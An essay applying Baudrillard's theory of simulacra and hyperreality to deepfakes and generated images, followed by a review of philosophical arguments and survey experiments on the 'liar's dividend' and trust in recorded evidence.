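# Baudrillard's hyperreality applied to deepfakes and synthetic media

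## What did Baudrillard mean by simulacra and hyperreality?

Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007) was a French social theorist who wrote about consumer goods, television and the media. He used "hyperreality" for a condition in which models and signs produce what counts as real, so that comparing an image with its original no longer serves a purpose. He usually used "simulacrum" for an image or sign that no longer depends on an original, though he also applied the word to older kinds of copy that do. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up both terms. Baudrillard Now (2026), a journal about his thought, includes an article titled "Deepfakes as the Ultimate Simulacra".

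A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that AI has generated or altered so that it depicts a person saying or doing something they did not. Synthetic media is a broader term for all AI-generated images, audio and video, whether or not they depict a real person or are meant to deceive. A face-swapped video of a politician is both a deepfake and synthetic media, while a generated picture of an imaginary valley is only synthetic media.

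Baudrillard died before deepfakes existed. He took his examples from plasterwork, factory goods, opinion polls, theme parks and televised war, and used them to build two separate classifications. In 1976 he divided modern history into three orders of simulacra, and in 1981 he listed four phases of the image.

### The orders of simulacra

In *Symbolic Exchange and Death*, Baudrillard (1976) gave each order of simulacra a period, a dominant way of making things and a "law of value", meaning a rule that sets what signs and goods are worth. Counterfeit dominates from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, under the natural law of value; production dominates the industrial era, under the market law; and simulation dominates the present, which he calls "code-governed", under the structural law. He took the economic vocabulary from Marxism, which he broke with in the early 1970s. In the Stanford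 Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jean Baudrillard*, Douglas Kellner describes the result as a parody of Marx's theory of history, with signs and models replacing the economy.

Baudrillard argues that counterfeiting needs a society in which people are free to imitate. In feudal and caste societies, signs were few and prohibitions fixed who could use them. Once competition between classes loosened social ranks, anyone could take up the marks of prestige, and imitation spread from clothing to architecture. He uses stucco as the emblem of this period, because Baroque builders used the plaster to imitate velvet curtains, wooden cornices and the curves of the body. Such a copy is valued for its likeness to nature, and the difference between copy and model still matters. The same is true of the automaton, the clockwork figure that entertained courtly society before the French Revolution and was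 interesting only in comparison with a living man. Baudrillard mentions an illusionist whose automaton was so perfect that he copied its jerky movements on stage to let the audience still tell the two apart.

A robot does not have to look like a person, because its purpose is to work. Factories make objects in series, meaning two or more identical objects, none of which is the original of the others. These objects are related by equivalence rather than resemblance, and they can be exchanged for one another on the market. Baudrillard credits the German critic Walter Benjamin with being the first to see, in film and photography, how much reproduction changes what is reproduced.

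In the order of simulation, designers plan things from the start to be reproduced, and every version comes from a model, with small, regulated differences. An item's structural value depends on its position, or what distinguishes it from the other variants, much as a word gets its meaning from its contrast with other words. Baudrillard took binary code and DNA as his prototypes. His everyday example is the opinion poll or referendum, in which, he writes, "the question induces the answer". The pollster sets the options before the public responds, so the poll generates an opinion from a model rather than copying one that people already held.

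This scheme covers much more than pictures. Baudrillard insists that simulacra involve social relations and power, and he sorts whole societies by how signs, goods and labour circulate in them. He also holds that "every order subsumes the previous order", so counterfeits persist after factories or codes arrive. An art forger today, for example, still makes counterfeits in a society organised mainly around models.

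Baudrillard defines the hyperreal at the end of the same chapter, starting from a definition of the real. For modern science and industry, he says, the real is whatever someone can reproduce exactly, such as an experiment that gives the same result under the same conditions or a part that matches every other part from the same mould. Once reproduction goes far enough, it no longer comes after reality, and the real becomes "that which is always already reproduced", which he calls the hyperreal. The term describes a reality that people make and recognise through its reproductions, so it does not mean "fake" or "very realistic".

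Kellner's usage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is looser. He applies the term to places and media that are more intense than ordinary life, including amusement parks, shopping malls, televised sport, virtual reality games and social networking sites. This usage is easier to apply because it identifies particular things as hyperreal. But Baudrillard wrote that "today reality itself is hyperrealist", and he included politics, economics and daily life. On his account, hyperreality is a condition of a society rather than a property of individual images.

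### The fractal stage

Baudrillard added a fourth stage in *The Transparency of Evil* (1990). Mulder (1990), in Mediamatic Magazine, lists the three older stages as use value, trade value and structural value, and describes the new, "fractal" stage as an epidemic in which everything acquires value. Baudrillard's remarks on art in the same book, which Kellner summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest what he meant. Art spreads into every part of life and talk about art multiplies, while the rules for telling art from other objects disappear, leaving more and more value and no standard to measure it by.

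It is unclear whether the fractal stage is a new order or only more of the same. Wade, in *Social Metaphors and Meaning in Fourth Order Simulacra*, concedes that it looks at first like an extension of simulation, but defends its independence by comparing it to a fractal, which contains copies of itself at every scale, and to a virus, which replicates through its host and can jump from one system to another. In 1976, Baudrillard had speculated that someone might invent simulacra of a higher order. Wade argues that the fourth order grew out of the hyperreal without anyone having to invent it.

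The comparisons are vivid, but Wade names no feature that would let an observer tell a fractal simulacrum from a simulated one. Replication from a code cannot distinguish them, because it was already the mark of simulation in 1976, with DNA as the model case. The fractal stage is therefore a weak basis for arguing that a particular technology has opened a new order.

### The phases of the image

The other classification comes from "The Precession of Simulacra", the essay with which Baudrillard (1981), in *Simulacra and Simulation*, opened the book. It concerns the relation between an image and whatever lies behind it, and it has four phases:

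1. The image reflects a basic reality.
2. It masks and distorts a basic reality.
3. It masks the absence of a basic reality.
4. It has no relation to any reality, and is a pure simulacrum.

"Basic" is the wording in Baudrillard's *Selected Writings* (1988); another English translation has "profound".

Baudrillard introduces the list with the Byzantine quarrel over religious images. People who venerated icons took them as reflections of God. Baudrillard argues that if the iconoclasts had thought icons merely distorted God, they would have had no reason to smash them, because people can live with a distorted truth. In his reading, they smashed icons because they suspected that the icons hid nothing, and that God had only ever existed as his own image. For him, the decisive turn is from signs that hide something to signs that hide the fact that there is nothing. This is speculative as church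 history, and he offers no testimony from any iconoclast. But it clarifies the logic of the phases, because the painted panel stays the same and only its relation to something beyond it changes.

The Byzantine icons also show that the phases differ from the three orders. Baudrillard discusses the icons in terms of reflection, distortion and absence, even though they predate the Renaissance, when the first order begins.

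| | Orders of simulacra | Phases of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1976; fractal stage added in 1990 | 1981 |
| What Baudrillard sorts | Societies, by how they make copies and assign value | Images, by their relation to a reality |
| Stages | Counterfeit, production, simulation; later the fractal stage | Reflects a reality; distorts it; masks its absence; has no relation to any |
| Periods | From the Renaissance to the present | No dates, though he calls the phases successive |
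| Position of "simulation" | Third | Fourth |

The last row accounts for a good deal of confusion. Baudrillard uses "simulation" for both the third order and the fourth phase, so a reader who matches the two lists by number will go wrong. Shapiro's *The Third Order of Simulacra* instead ties the order of simulation to the image that masks an absence. The 1981 essay gives this reading some support, because it uses the older numbering in places. It calls Disneyland a "third-order simulation" and describes it as concealing that something is missing. But Baudrillard never states a general rule for converting one scheme into the other. Calling an image "third-order" and saying that it "masks an absence" are different claims, and each needs its own argument.

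### The map and the feigned illness

The 1981 essay opens with a fable by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, in which an empire's cartographers draw a map so detailed that it covers the whole territory. The map then frays and rots away in the desert. Baudrillard reverses the story. Under simulation, he writes, "it is the map that precedes the territory", and the scraps of territory rot instead. The "precession" of the title means that the model comes first and people produce the reality to fit it, as when a poll generates an opinion.

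Baudrillard calls the fable useless even when reversed, though readers often stop before the paragraph where he says so. Saying that the map comes first still assumes that one can tell map from territory, and he thinks this difference has disappeared. He illustrates this with the painted caves at Lascaux, which the authorities closed to protect them. They had an exact replica built five hundred metres away, where visitors could glimpse the original through a peephole before touring the copy. No one mistook one for the other, but Baudrillard concludes that "the duplication suffices to render both artificial". The original has become the thing that the replica copies, and this change doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

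Baudrillard defines dissimulating as hiding what one has and simulating as feigning what one does not have, but simulating is more than pretending. Someone who pretends to be ill can go to bed and groan, but he is still well, and a doctor could find that out. Someone who simulates an illness, in the definition Baudrillard takes from Littré's French dictionary, produces some of the symptoms in himself. The doctor cannot call these symptoms false, because they are real, but the illness that should be causing them is missing. Simulation therefore undoes the difference between true and false, which pretence only hides. Baudrillard sees the army accepting this reasoning when it discharges a good simulator just as it would a real madman: "If he acts crazy so well, then he must be mad."

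Baudrillard's example of simulated illness does not prove as much as he wants it to. From the premise that any symptom can be produced, he infers that every illness may count as simulated and that medicine "loses its meaning". But he also quotes a psychiatric claim from 1865 that symptoms of madness appear in a particular order, which the simulator does not know. This is a sensible answer, because the history of a case may do much to show whether an illness is real even when a single symptom cannot. Baudrillard dismisses the claim as an attempt to save the principle of truth at all costs, but does not show that it is wrong.

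Baudrillard makes the same argument about public events. After a bombing in Italy, he says, one could blame the extreme left, the extreme right, centrists who wanted to discredit both, or the police. He calls all of these explanations "equally true" and sees no hope that proof will settle the question. Taken literally, this is wrong, since particular people planted the bomb. It is much more plausible as a description of an audience that has every explanation ready before the facts come in, and whose members treat any new evidence as support for the explanation they already prefer.

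### Disneyland

Baudrillard accepts the conventional reading of Disneyland as an idealised picture of America, with the country's values in miniature and its conflicts left out, but he thinks it is incomplete. In terms of the phases, this reading treats the park as an image that distorts a reality. He argues that the park also makes the rest of America seem real. Because everyone agrees that Disneyland is imaginary, people can assume that the world outside is real, when in his view Los Angeles and the America around it are just as much a product of models and images. The park's childishness similarly suggests that the adults are somewhere else.

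Baudrillard argues that visitors know Disneyland is imaginary, and that labeling it as such leads them to believe the world outside it is real. He interprets the Watergate affair the same way, claiming that the press restored the belief that ordinary politics follows moral rules by treating one abuse of power as a scandal. He reports no evidence about what visitors or newspaper readers came to believe, so both cases remain interpretations. Still, the mechanism he proposes, that marking one thing as unreal can raise people's trust in whatever is unmarked, is definite enough to look for elsewhere.

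### The Gulf War essays

Baudrillard's best-known provocation concerns the 1991 Gulf War between Iraq and a US-led coalition. He published "The Gulf War will not take place" a few days before the fighting began, claimed during the war that it was not really taking place, and wrote afterwards that it had not taken place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the episode was a media spectacle and not a genuine war.

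That is a claim about what kind of event it was. Someone can believe that planners and broadcasters shaped the conflict so thoroughly that the word "war" no longer fitted, and still accept that bombs fell and people died. Baudrillard also argued that the conflict had a political function, to bring Islam into what politicians were then calling the New World Order, which would make little sense if he had thought that nothing happened. However, he chose titles that invite this cruder reading.

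In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kellner objects instead that words such as "simulation" and "hyperreality" emphasize the high-tech, televised side of the war but leave out the concrete causes and interests that would explain it, and that Baudrillard says little even about how the media worked. Kellner also points to Baudrillard's poor record on current events. In a 1989 essay, shortly before the Berlin Wall came down, Baudrillard took the wall as the sign of a frozen history in which nothing more could happen.

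## Are deepfakes simulacra, and do generated images begin a new order?

Baudrillard used "simulacrum" broadly enough to include counterfeits, and in that sense every deepfake is a simulacrum. Writers who apply the word to deepfakes usually mean that these videos have no original and belong to the fourth phase of the image or to an order that comes after simulation. This stronger claim needs checking case by case, because face swaps, wholly generated portraits and AI satire relate to the world in different ways.

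### A face-swapped politician

Millière (2022), in *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media*, breaks face swapping into three steps. Software first finds and crops the faces in pictures of one person, here the politician, and in a video of somebody else. It then trains a network to compress both faces into a common set of features and reconstruct each face from them. Finally, it generates the politician's face with the other person's pose and expression, fits it into the video, and blends and sharpens the result.

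The process therefore needs two originals. The deception also depends on the real politician, because the video misleads viewers only if they recognise the face and believe that this person did what they see. A genuine recording of the same occasion could prove them wrong. Such a video belongs to the phase in which an image masks and distorts a reality. It also resembles the counterfeits of Baudrillard's earliest order, because it is meant to be a likeness. The software works from a code and can produce endless variants, which is characteristic of simulation, but Baudrillard allowed for such mixtures when he wrote that each order subsumes the previous one.

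Many of the definitions that *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects from the research literature describe similar cases, such as impersonation, manipulated faces or the replacement of one identity by another. "Copy without an original" is the wrong description for deepfakes of that kind.

### A portrait of nobody

A generative adversarial network, a design from 2014, can produce a photorealistic portrait of a person who never existed. It consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates faces, the other classifies images as real or generated, and both improve until the generated faces look convincing. Many later tools work from a written prompt. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) contrasts their entirely synthetic output with the face swapping used in most deepfakes.

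Such a portrait is the best candidate for the fourth phase because there is no real sitter to compare it with. The Week's *Jean Baudrillard philosopher who predicted artificial intelligence thirty years before ChatGPT* (2025) calls the arrival of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, "a perfectly logical step" in the development of simulations.

Painters have invented faces for centuries, so a portrait without a sitter is not new. But a generated portrait looks like a photograph, which people take as evidence that someone stood in front of a camera. Its classification therefore depends on how it is presented. If a company uses the portrait as the profile picture of a satisfied customer, it hides the fact that there is no customer, which puts it in the third phase. On a website that announces that none of its faces are real, the same picture hides nothing, and the fourth phase fits better.

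Even there, the portrait derives from real photographs. Developers train the network on a vast number of them, and Millière points out that its output inherits properties from them. A network may even memorise a photograph and return a near copy, and he knew of no method that could rule this out completely. He relates this to the philosopher Kendall Walton's view that photographs are "transparent", meaning that people see the world through them because the objects in front of the camera mechanically cause the picture. Millière argues that a generated face is not completely opaque in this sense, since it too comes mechanically from photographs of real faces.

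This defeats the literal claim that the portrait has no relation to any reality, but the relation is only to faces in general. The training photographs determine which combinations of eyes, skin and light look plausible, but they don't make the portrait an accurate or inaccurate picture of anyone. The portrait also still belongs to the order of simulation, because even when designers build a model from measurements of the world, the model comes before everything they make from it.

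The distinction between images with an original and images without one is also less sharp than the phases suggest. Software that edits a photograph with a generative network may first search for the closest image the network can produce, then alter that image instead of the photograph. In Millière's example, which starts from a photograph of Bertrand Russell, the philosopher remains recognisable, but his pipe has vanished, details of his face and the lighting have changed, and no part of the original photograph survives. Many smartphone cameras also add detail that the sensor never recorded, even to ordinary snapshots.

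### "Trump Gaza"

On 4 February 2025, US President Donald Trump suggested expelling the nearly two million Palestinians living in the Gaza Strip and turning the territory into a "Riviera of the Middle East". *Trump Gaza AI video creators say they intended for it to be satire* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, whose Los Angeles company makes commercials, produced an AI video depicting this "Riviera" in eight hours while trying out a new software product. It shows yachts, belly dancers, Elon Musk eating a pita and a gold statue of Trump. Vromen posted it on 6 February and deleted it a few hours later. On 25 February Trump posted it on his Truth Social account without explanation. The makers said they had meant it as satire and did not know how he had found it.

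The sociologist Nello Barile, who wrote "Deepfakes as the Ultimate Simulacra" for Baudrillard Now, says the White House website reposted the video immediately. But according to Nolan and BBC News' *Creator of viral AI Trump Gaza video warns of possible dangers*, Trump posted it on Truth Social. Nolan dates his post almost three weeks after Vromen's.

The video meets the definition of a deepfake because it shows Musk doing things he did not do, but neither its makers nor Trump presented it as a record of events. As satire, it distorts reality by exaggerating a real proposal. Once Trump posted it, unaltered, it could serve as an advertisement for the policy it had mocked. Barile calls it a manifesto for the most extreme ambitions of the Israeli and global right. In that role, it resembles the map that precedes the territory, since the picture of the resort comes first and someone might build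 the resort to match. But architects' drawings and political posters also show things before they exist, and AI mainly made this video quick to produce. Nolan reports widespread condemnation, but that does not show that the video made the plan seem more real to anyone.

Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher quoted by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, says that Trump's other AI videos attract attention and that he can call them a joke, parody or satire if anyone asks. Proving that such a video is artificial achieves little, because nobody claimed it was real.

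### Do deepfakes lack originals?

Smith (2025), in *Applied Baudrillard*, puts deepfakes at the fourth and highest stage of simulation, where copies have no originals. However, his definition of a deepfake includes wholly generated people who never lived, and only these examples support his claim. Barile similarly takes the phrase "copies without an original" from Graham Meikle's book *Deepfakes*, where it describes new images generated by trained networks, but then spends much of his article on real people. Many of his examples are pornographic videos that use celebrities' faces without their consent; one site he mentions held around 478 items on a single film star. Such videos attract viewers and hurt their victims because the victims are real people.

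Smith's more interesting argument is about the usual response to deepfakes, which is to expose them. Exposing an image assumes that there is a truth behind it. Smith thinks this critique suits only the second stage, where an image distorts a reality, and stops working once "the real is the virtual". The argument has some force for the portrait of a person who doesn't exist, since there is no true face to reveal. But it doesn't apply to the video of the face-swapped politician, which is a second-stage image by Smith's own list, so exposing it is the appropriate response.

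Smith, though, argues that Baudrillard is concerned mainly with simulation's destruction of "symbolic exchange", rather than with the confusion of real and virtual. Symbolic exchange is Baudrillard's term for direct, reciprocal relations such as gift-giving and festivals. On this reading, an accurate news bulletin and a deepfake have the same fault, because both replace those relations with images on a screen. This is faithful to much of Baudrillard's work, but it means the theory explains little about how a deepfake differs from any other broadcast.

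Konzack (2025), in *Generative AI, Simulacra, and the Transformation of Media Production*, applies the phases to advertising, film and television. His examples include a Nike advertisement that simulates the tennis player Serena Williams, the AI-scripted film *Sunspring*, and *Nothing, Forever*, a fully automated sitcom. He argues that AI-driven works increasingly operate as simulations detached from any real referent. But the Nike advertisement has a real referent in Williams. Sitcoms have never needed one, and if invented characters were enough to place a work in the fourth phase, every novel would belong there too.

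Konzack also gives an older example, which works better. In 1991, engineers combined the voice of the singer Natalie Cole with a 1951 recording by her dead father, Nat King Cole, to create a duet the two had never sung. The voices are real although the shared performance never happened, much as a person who simulates an illness, in Baudrillard's example, has real symptoms without the illness. Listeners could know how the duet was made and still find it moving.

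In *AI's Perfect Crime* (Baudrillard Now, 2025), Debrix attacks the distinction between real and simulated on which these classifications depend. In Baudrillard's later work, the "perfect crime" is the elimination of the real world by completing it. Once machines have calculated and verified everything, nothing remains that resists human designs or differs from them. Debrix argues that people wanted this outcome and built machines to achieve it, so AI is carrying out an old human project. He therefore reads warnings about losing control of AI, and attempts to align it with human values, as mourning for a human subject that was already disappearing.

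Debrix then turns to deepfakes, which he says many scholars assign to the third phase, as images that mask an absence. He objects that this still assumes a meaningful real world where the original person can be found. In his view, deepfakes prepare the move to the fourth phase, because AI systems themselves can now remix all human experience as data. But remixing a woman's voice does not remove the difference between what she said and what the software made her say. The perfect crime is also an awkward fit for deepfakes, because they only make recordings harder to verify, whereas Debrix describes a world with nothing left to verify.

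### Hyperreality and successful fakery

Journalists often use "hyperreality" to mean a convincing fake. Kperogi (2025), in *With AI, We're Now Fully in Baudrillard's Hyperreality*, starts closer to Baudrillard's meaning, writing that simulation has overtaken the real "not by deceiving us but by seducing us". His best example is cosmetic surgery. Surgeons reshape women's bodies to match a look that celebrities and digital images have made popular, and natural bodies then seem inadequate. People can remake reality after a model in this way without anyone being fooled. But Kperogi also cites his father-in-law, who excitedly shared videos of Trump and of Burkina Faso's leader Ibrahim Traoré, then learned that AI had generated them. This was ordinary deception, and it frustrated him because he still cared whether the videos were genuine.

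Myers and Story (2026), in *The Sloppy Hyperreality of Sora*, distinguish Baudrillard's hyperreality from "hyperreal" as a description of visual quality. OpenAI advertised Sora, its social media app for AI-generated videos, as offering "hyperreal motion and sound", which they take to mean visual quality. They illustrate Baudrillard's meaning with someone who admires a sunset because it looks almost as beautiful as a film, and with tourists in Rome who seek out cafés that match a Hollywood image.

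Myers and Story also reverse the Disneyland argument. They suggest that obviously artificial AI videos might make some viewers notice how artificial the rest of their media is, instead of making it seem real. But they think the videos could equally deepen hyperreality.

### The case for a new order

Baudrillard described the orders of simulacra as "parallel to the changes in the law of value", in a passage that Lucien Oulahbib quotes in Baudrillard Now. Each order also has its own relation to the real. By this account, a new order should change both the law of value and the relation to the real, not just produce better or more numerous fakes.

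Cunningham (2024), in *Simulacra on steroids*, proposes "generative hyperreality" as a fifth stage, in which AI simulates the act of creation and the difference between original and copy becomes irrelevant. The paper is about AI art, not deepfakes. Cunningham gets five stages by merging Baudrillard's orders and phases into one series, then looks for each stage in the history of image generators. He treats the abstract patterns of early systems as reflecting reality, for example, though it is hard to see what reality they reflected.

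The fifth stage also adds less than Cunningham suggests, because in Baudrillard's scheme factory series had already done away with originals. Cunningham acknowledges that generators need vast collections of human-made work, and mentions LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion images. His case depends on who or what creates a picture, which is a question about authorship. The pictures still get their value from the market, as in his example of an AI-generated portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018.

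In *All watched over by machines of loving grace*, Freund (2025) uses the term "meta-simulacra" for AI systems that construct reality through feedback between algorithmic predictions and human behaviour. This feedback may be faster and more personal than anything Baudrillard knew, but opinion polls, as he described them, already worked this way.

Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, comes closest to passing the test, because he looks at how synthetic media make money. Some musicians and entrepreneurs use software to generate endless ambient tracks, have bots play them, and collect small payments from platforms such as Spotify. Berry cites an estimate that artificial listening made up as much as 10% of all streams in 2021. He calls this "automimetric production", in which software both makes and plays the music and the income hardly depends on human listeners. He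 also believes that AI is beginning to reshape consciousness, and that this goes "over and beyond" Baudrillard's simulacra.

The streaming scheme does not amount to a new law of value. The bots are counterfeit listeners in an ordinary market. They earn money only because the platform counts them as people, and the income stops if the platform detects them.

Berry's other example is better. In 2013, bots accounted for as much of YouTube's traffic as people did, and some employees feared an "inversion", in which the fraud-detection system would start treating bots as real and people as fake. That would have changed what counted as a real visitor, but Baudrillard's concept of hyperreality already covers cases where a model sets the standard for reality.

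Generative AI fits Baudrillard's order of simulation closely. Millière argues that it breaks with older editing tools because every output comes from a continuous space of possibilities. A user can rotate a generated car by degrees, or gradually change its colour, while everything else stays the same. This is an important change in how people make pictures, but in Baudrillard's scheme it is a pure case of a model and its variants.

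Rath (2026), in *Baudrillard and AI*, treats generative AI as something Baudrillard predicted. Rath and two colleagues gave 44 design students in Pretoria a branding project in 2023, and 38 reported that prompts alone produced little that was apt, distinctive or well designed. One student wrote that the software was built to provide "the best of averages". The tools have improved since, but the phrase still describes making things from a model well. Smith places deepfakes at the highest stage, but he also sees continuity, describing immersive virtual worlds as extending an old process.

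The relation to the real may not have changed in the way a new order would require. Oleg Maltsev, also writing in the 2026 issue of Baudrillard Now, argues that AI makes documentary photographs more important because people start asking who took a picture, where, and whether other frames exist. He offers no data, but if he is right, comparing images with what they show is becoming more important, whereas under hyperreality it should stop mattering.

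### Idealism and testability

Critics have long accused Baudrillard of idealism, meaning that he treats signs as if they were independent of material life. Smith cites Kellner's 1989 label "semiological idealist" and a later complaint that Baudrillard "lost track of the material world", but rejects both as basic misreadings. He replies that Baudrillard thought symbolic exchange was vanishing, not the physical world, and that the power of signs and codes is itself part of how capitalism works. Smith's examples include non-fungible tokens, whose buyers own a number on a digital ledger while anyone can view the same picture.

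This answers the cruder version of the charge, since people pay money for those tokens and the computers behind them use a great deal of energy, so a theory of signs can have a material subject. It does not answer the complaint that the theory can be made to fit anything. Smith sees the same "new nihilism" in cryptocurrency enthusiasts and in people who consume little, save hard and retire early. If speculation and thrift both confirm the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Smith also holds that countercultural resistance only reinforced the illusion of alternatives, so even opposition counts as support for the theory. Debrix protects his argument in a similar way, by claiming that people who insist on the difference between human and machine reality are hiding humanity's part in its own disappearance.

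Some of the narrower claims are easier to test. Researchers can measure whether seeing obvious fakes raises or lowers trust in other media, whether people stop checking recordings against events once they know fakes are common, and whether politicians benefit from doubt about recordings when they dismiss a genuine one.

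## Do deepfakes weaken trust in recorded evidence?

Deepfakes could weaken trust in recordings in two ways. They may make people warier of all recordings, and they give anyone caught on a genuine one a new excuse, which is to call it a deepfake. Experiments show that this excuse can work, although the results for video conflict. The experiments have found little change in people's general trust in the media.

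### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Most of the harms they describe come instead from fakes that convince people of something that never happened. Because the public has heard that software can fabricate convincing recordings, someone recorded doing something damaging can claim that the recording is fabricated. Listeners cannot easily rule that out, because a general suspicion of video applies to real footage as much as to fakes. If enough of them withhold judgement, the person escapes the consequences without anyone having made a deepfake.

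Chesney and Citron argue that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. A campaign warning that any video might be fake gives a liar grounds to dismiss a real one. It also gives the accused's supporters a respectable reason to ignore unwelcome evidence. Other kinds of education may not have this effect. Someone who has learned to trace a clip to its source, for example, should be less likely to accept a bare denial.

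The liar's dividend differs from hyperreality because it presupposes that the person did say or do what the recording shows. In Baudrillard's terms, the liar is pretending rather than simulating, and someone could still expose the lie. The denial also works only on people who care whether the recording is real. An audience that no longer distinguished real from fake would have no reason to forgive a politician because a tape was fake.

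Chesney and Citron come closest to Baudrillard when they warn that the most prominent voices gain power once "truth becomes a matter of opinion". They also connect the liar's dividend to a growing distrust of news, and remark in passing that one might label such attitudes "postmodernist or nihilist". Their note cites a newspaper column about whether Donald Trump is a postmodernist or just a liar, and does not mention Baudrillard. Elsewhere they call digital avatars "simulacrums" of oneself and convincing fakes "hyper-realistic", using both words in their everyday senses.

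Politicians were dismissing recordings before deepfakes became widely known in December 2017. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives two examples from earlier in 2017. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that recordings of him insulting women and Black people were "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Mentioning some fakes let him cast doubt on the rest without showing that any particular picture was false.

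Suspicion of a video had more serious consequences in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and been out of public view for months when a video of him appeared in late 2018. Some opponents called it a deepfake, and some believed that he was dead and that the military was using his image to keep power. The accusation contributed to a failed coup. Bongo later reappeared, and the video was probably genuine. The people who rejected it may have sincerely believed it was fake, so this was not a standard liar's dividend, but it shows that suspicion can do damage without a lie or a deepfake.

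### Recordings as a check on testimony

The Gabon case comes from *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020). Rini, a philosopher, thinks general distrust is a greater danger than deception. People learn most of what they know from testimony, meaning what others tell them. They can reasonably rely on it because insincere or careless speakers risk their reputations. Rini argues that recordings support this system as a "backstop" in two ways.

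Rini calls the first acute correction, when a recording exposes a false account. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office showed him ordering the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. The second is passive regulation, in which people speak more carefully because someone might have recorded the event they are describing. Rini considers this more important because it works even when no recording exists.

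Rini expects "backstop crises", in which a recording seems to settle a dispute until a claim that it is a deepfake reopens the dispute. As these crises accumulate, she expects people to treat recordings like testimony, only as reliable as whoever made them. Recordings could then no longer be used to correct errors in testimony, and people would have less reason to be truthful about public events. Rini admits that this is speculative, and a 2018 case shows that denying a recording can fail. Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official, was confronted with a reporter's recording that supported her accusation of sexual harassment against him. He said he could not recognise the voice because he heard his own only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned.

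Don Fallis, another philosopher, describes the damage as a loss of information. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he argued that people trust video partly because it is expensive and slow to fake, and that once faking is cheap, a video would be no better evidence "than a drawing". He developed the argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), using a theory of how signals carry information.

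Deepfakes can weaken genuine and fake videos equally as evidence, because viewers cannot tell them apart. Suppose a certain kind of video turns up in 80 of every 100 cases where the event happened, and in 1 of every 100 where it did not. A viewer who began with even odds should put the odds that the event happened at 80 to 1 after seeing the video. If easily made fakes raise the second figure to 20 in 100, the same video supports odds of only 4 to 1. The viewer may still end up with a true belief, but on weaker grounds. *Real Fakes*, which takes up Fallis's proposal, similarly holds that fakes can interfere with knowledge even where they leave true beliefs intact.

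Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that Rini misunderstands how recordings give people knowledge. She treats watching a video as a kind of perception that does not depend on trusting anyone. He compares it to reading a thermometer, which means relying on the people who designed and maintained the instrument. A viewer likewise relies on the people who film, edit and distribute recordings, and on the rules that govern them. Borrowing an argument from the philosopher Dominic Lopes, he says that news photographs stayed credible after digital editing became easy because newsrooms punish manipulation as misconduct.

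On this view, deepfakes still do harm, because passing one off as real breaks those rules and weakens trust in video generally. But video already required trust before deepfakes existed. For Habgood-Coote, the loss that Fallis describes is a change of degree, so it gives no reason to think that people are losing touch with a common reality. He also doubts that testimony needs a single foundation, because people can check different witnesses against one another.

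Rini had anticipated the comparison with edited photographs. She answers that video and sound grip people more than stills do, and that software could quickly supply a second fake to corroborate the first. The second point is a problem for anyone judging an anonymous clip. Habgood-Coote's account works better for organisations with a reputation to lose than for bystanders, who face no professional penalty for faking a video. But it explains why trust need not collapse everywhere at once, since a broadcaster can vouch for its footage in a way that an unknown uploader cannot.

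Neither philosopher describes hyperreality. If Rini's fears came true, people would find it harder to learn what happened, but there would still be facts to learn. She says she knows of nothing in continental philosophy that bears directly on her claims, though she points to Walter Benjamin's essay on mechanical reproduction, which Baudrillard also drew on.

### Five experiments in the United States

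Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant watched a video or read a transcript of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some participants then saw an invented statement from the politician dismissing the story as false or the video as a deepfake, while others saw no response.

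The researchers wrote two versions of this statement. One stressed that widespread misinformation makes it hard to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Both versions of the denial increased support for the politician when the reports were written. In the first study, 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a denial. An exact repeat in November 2022 found a drop in opposition of about 9 percentage points. Across the four studies that compared denial with silence, appealing to uncertainty raised support by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and attacking opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and political psychologists usually call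 an effect of 0.2 medium. Supporters of the opposing party also became more favourable to the politician.

The results for video are more relevant to recorded evidence, and there the denials mostly failed, with no clear effect in three of four tests. The exception was the attack on opponents in the November 2022 study, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Only 8% of participants in that study had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first study, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that awareness helps liars. But the later study also took place just after the midterm elections and recruited people through a different company, so Schiff and colleagues could not tell which change mattered. The appeal to uncertainty, which is closest to the original idea of the dividend, had no clear effect in the video tests of either study.

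The gap between text and video may also be partly due to the wording. Participants who read the transcript saw the politician deny a story, while those who watched the video saw him make the bolder claim that someone had fabricated footage.

One of the five studies compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, using written reports only. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology. It was only 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the apparent benefit of public awareness of fakes may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denying an accusation. Awareness of fakes may also now make plain denials more believable, but the study could not test this.

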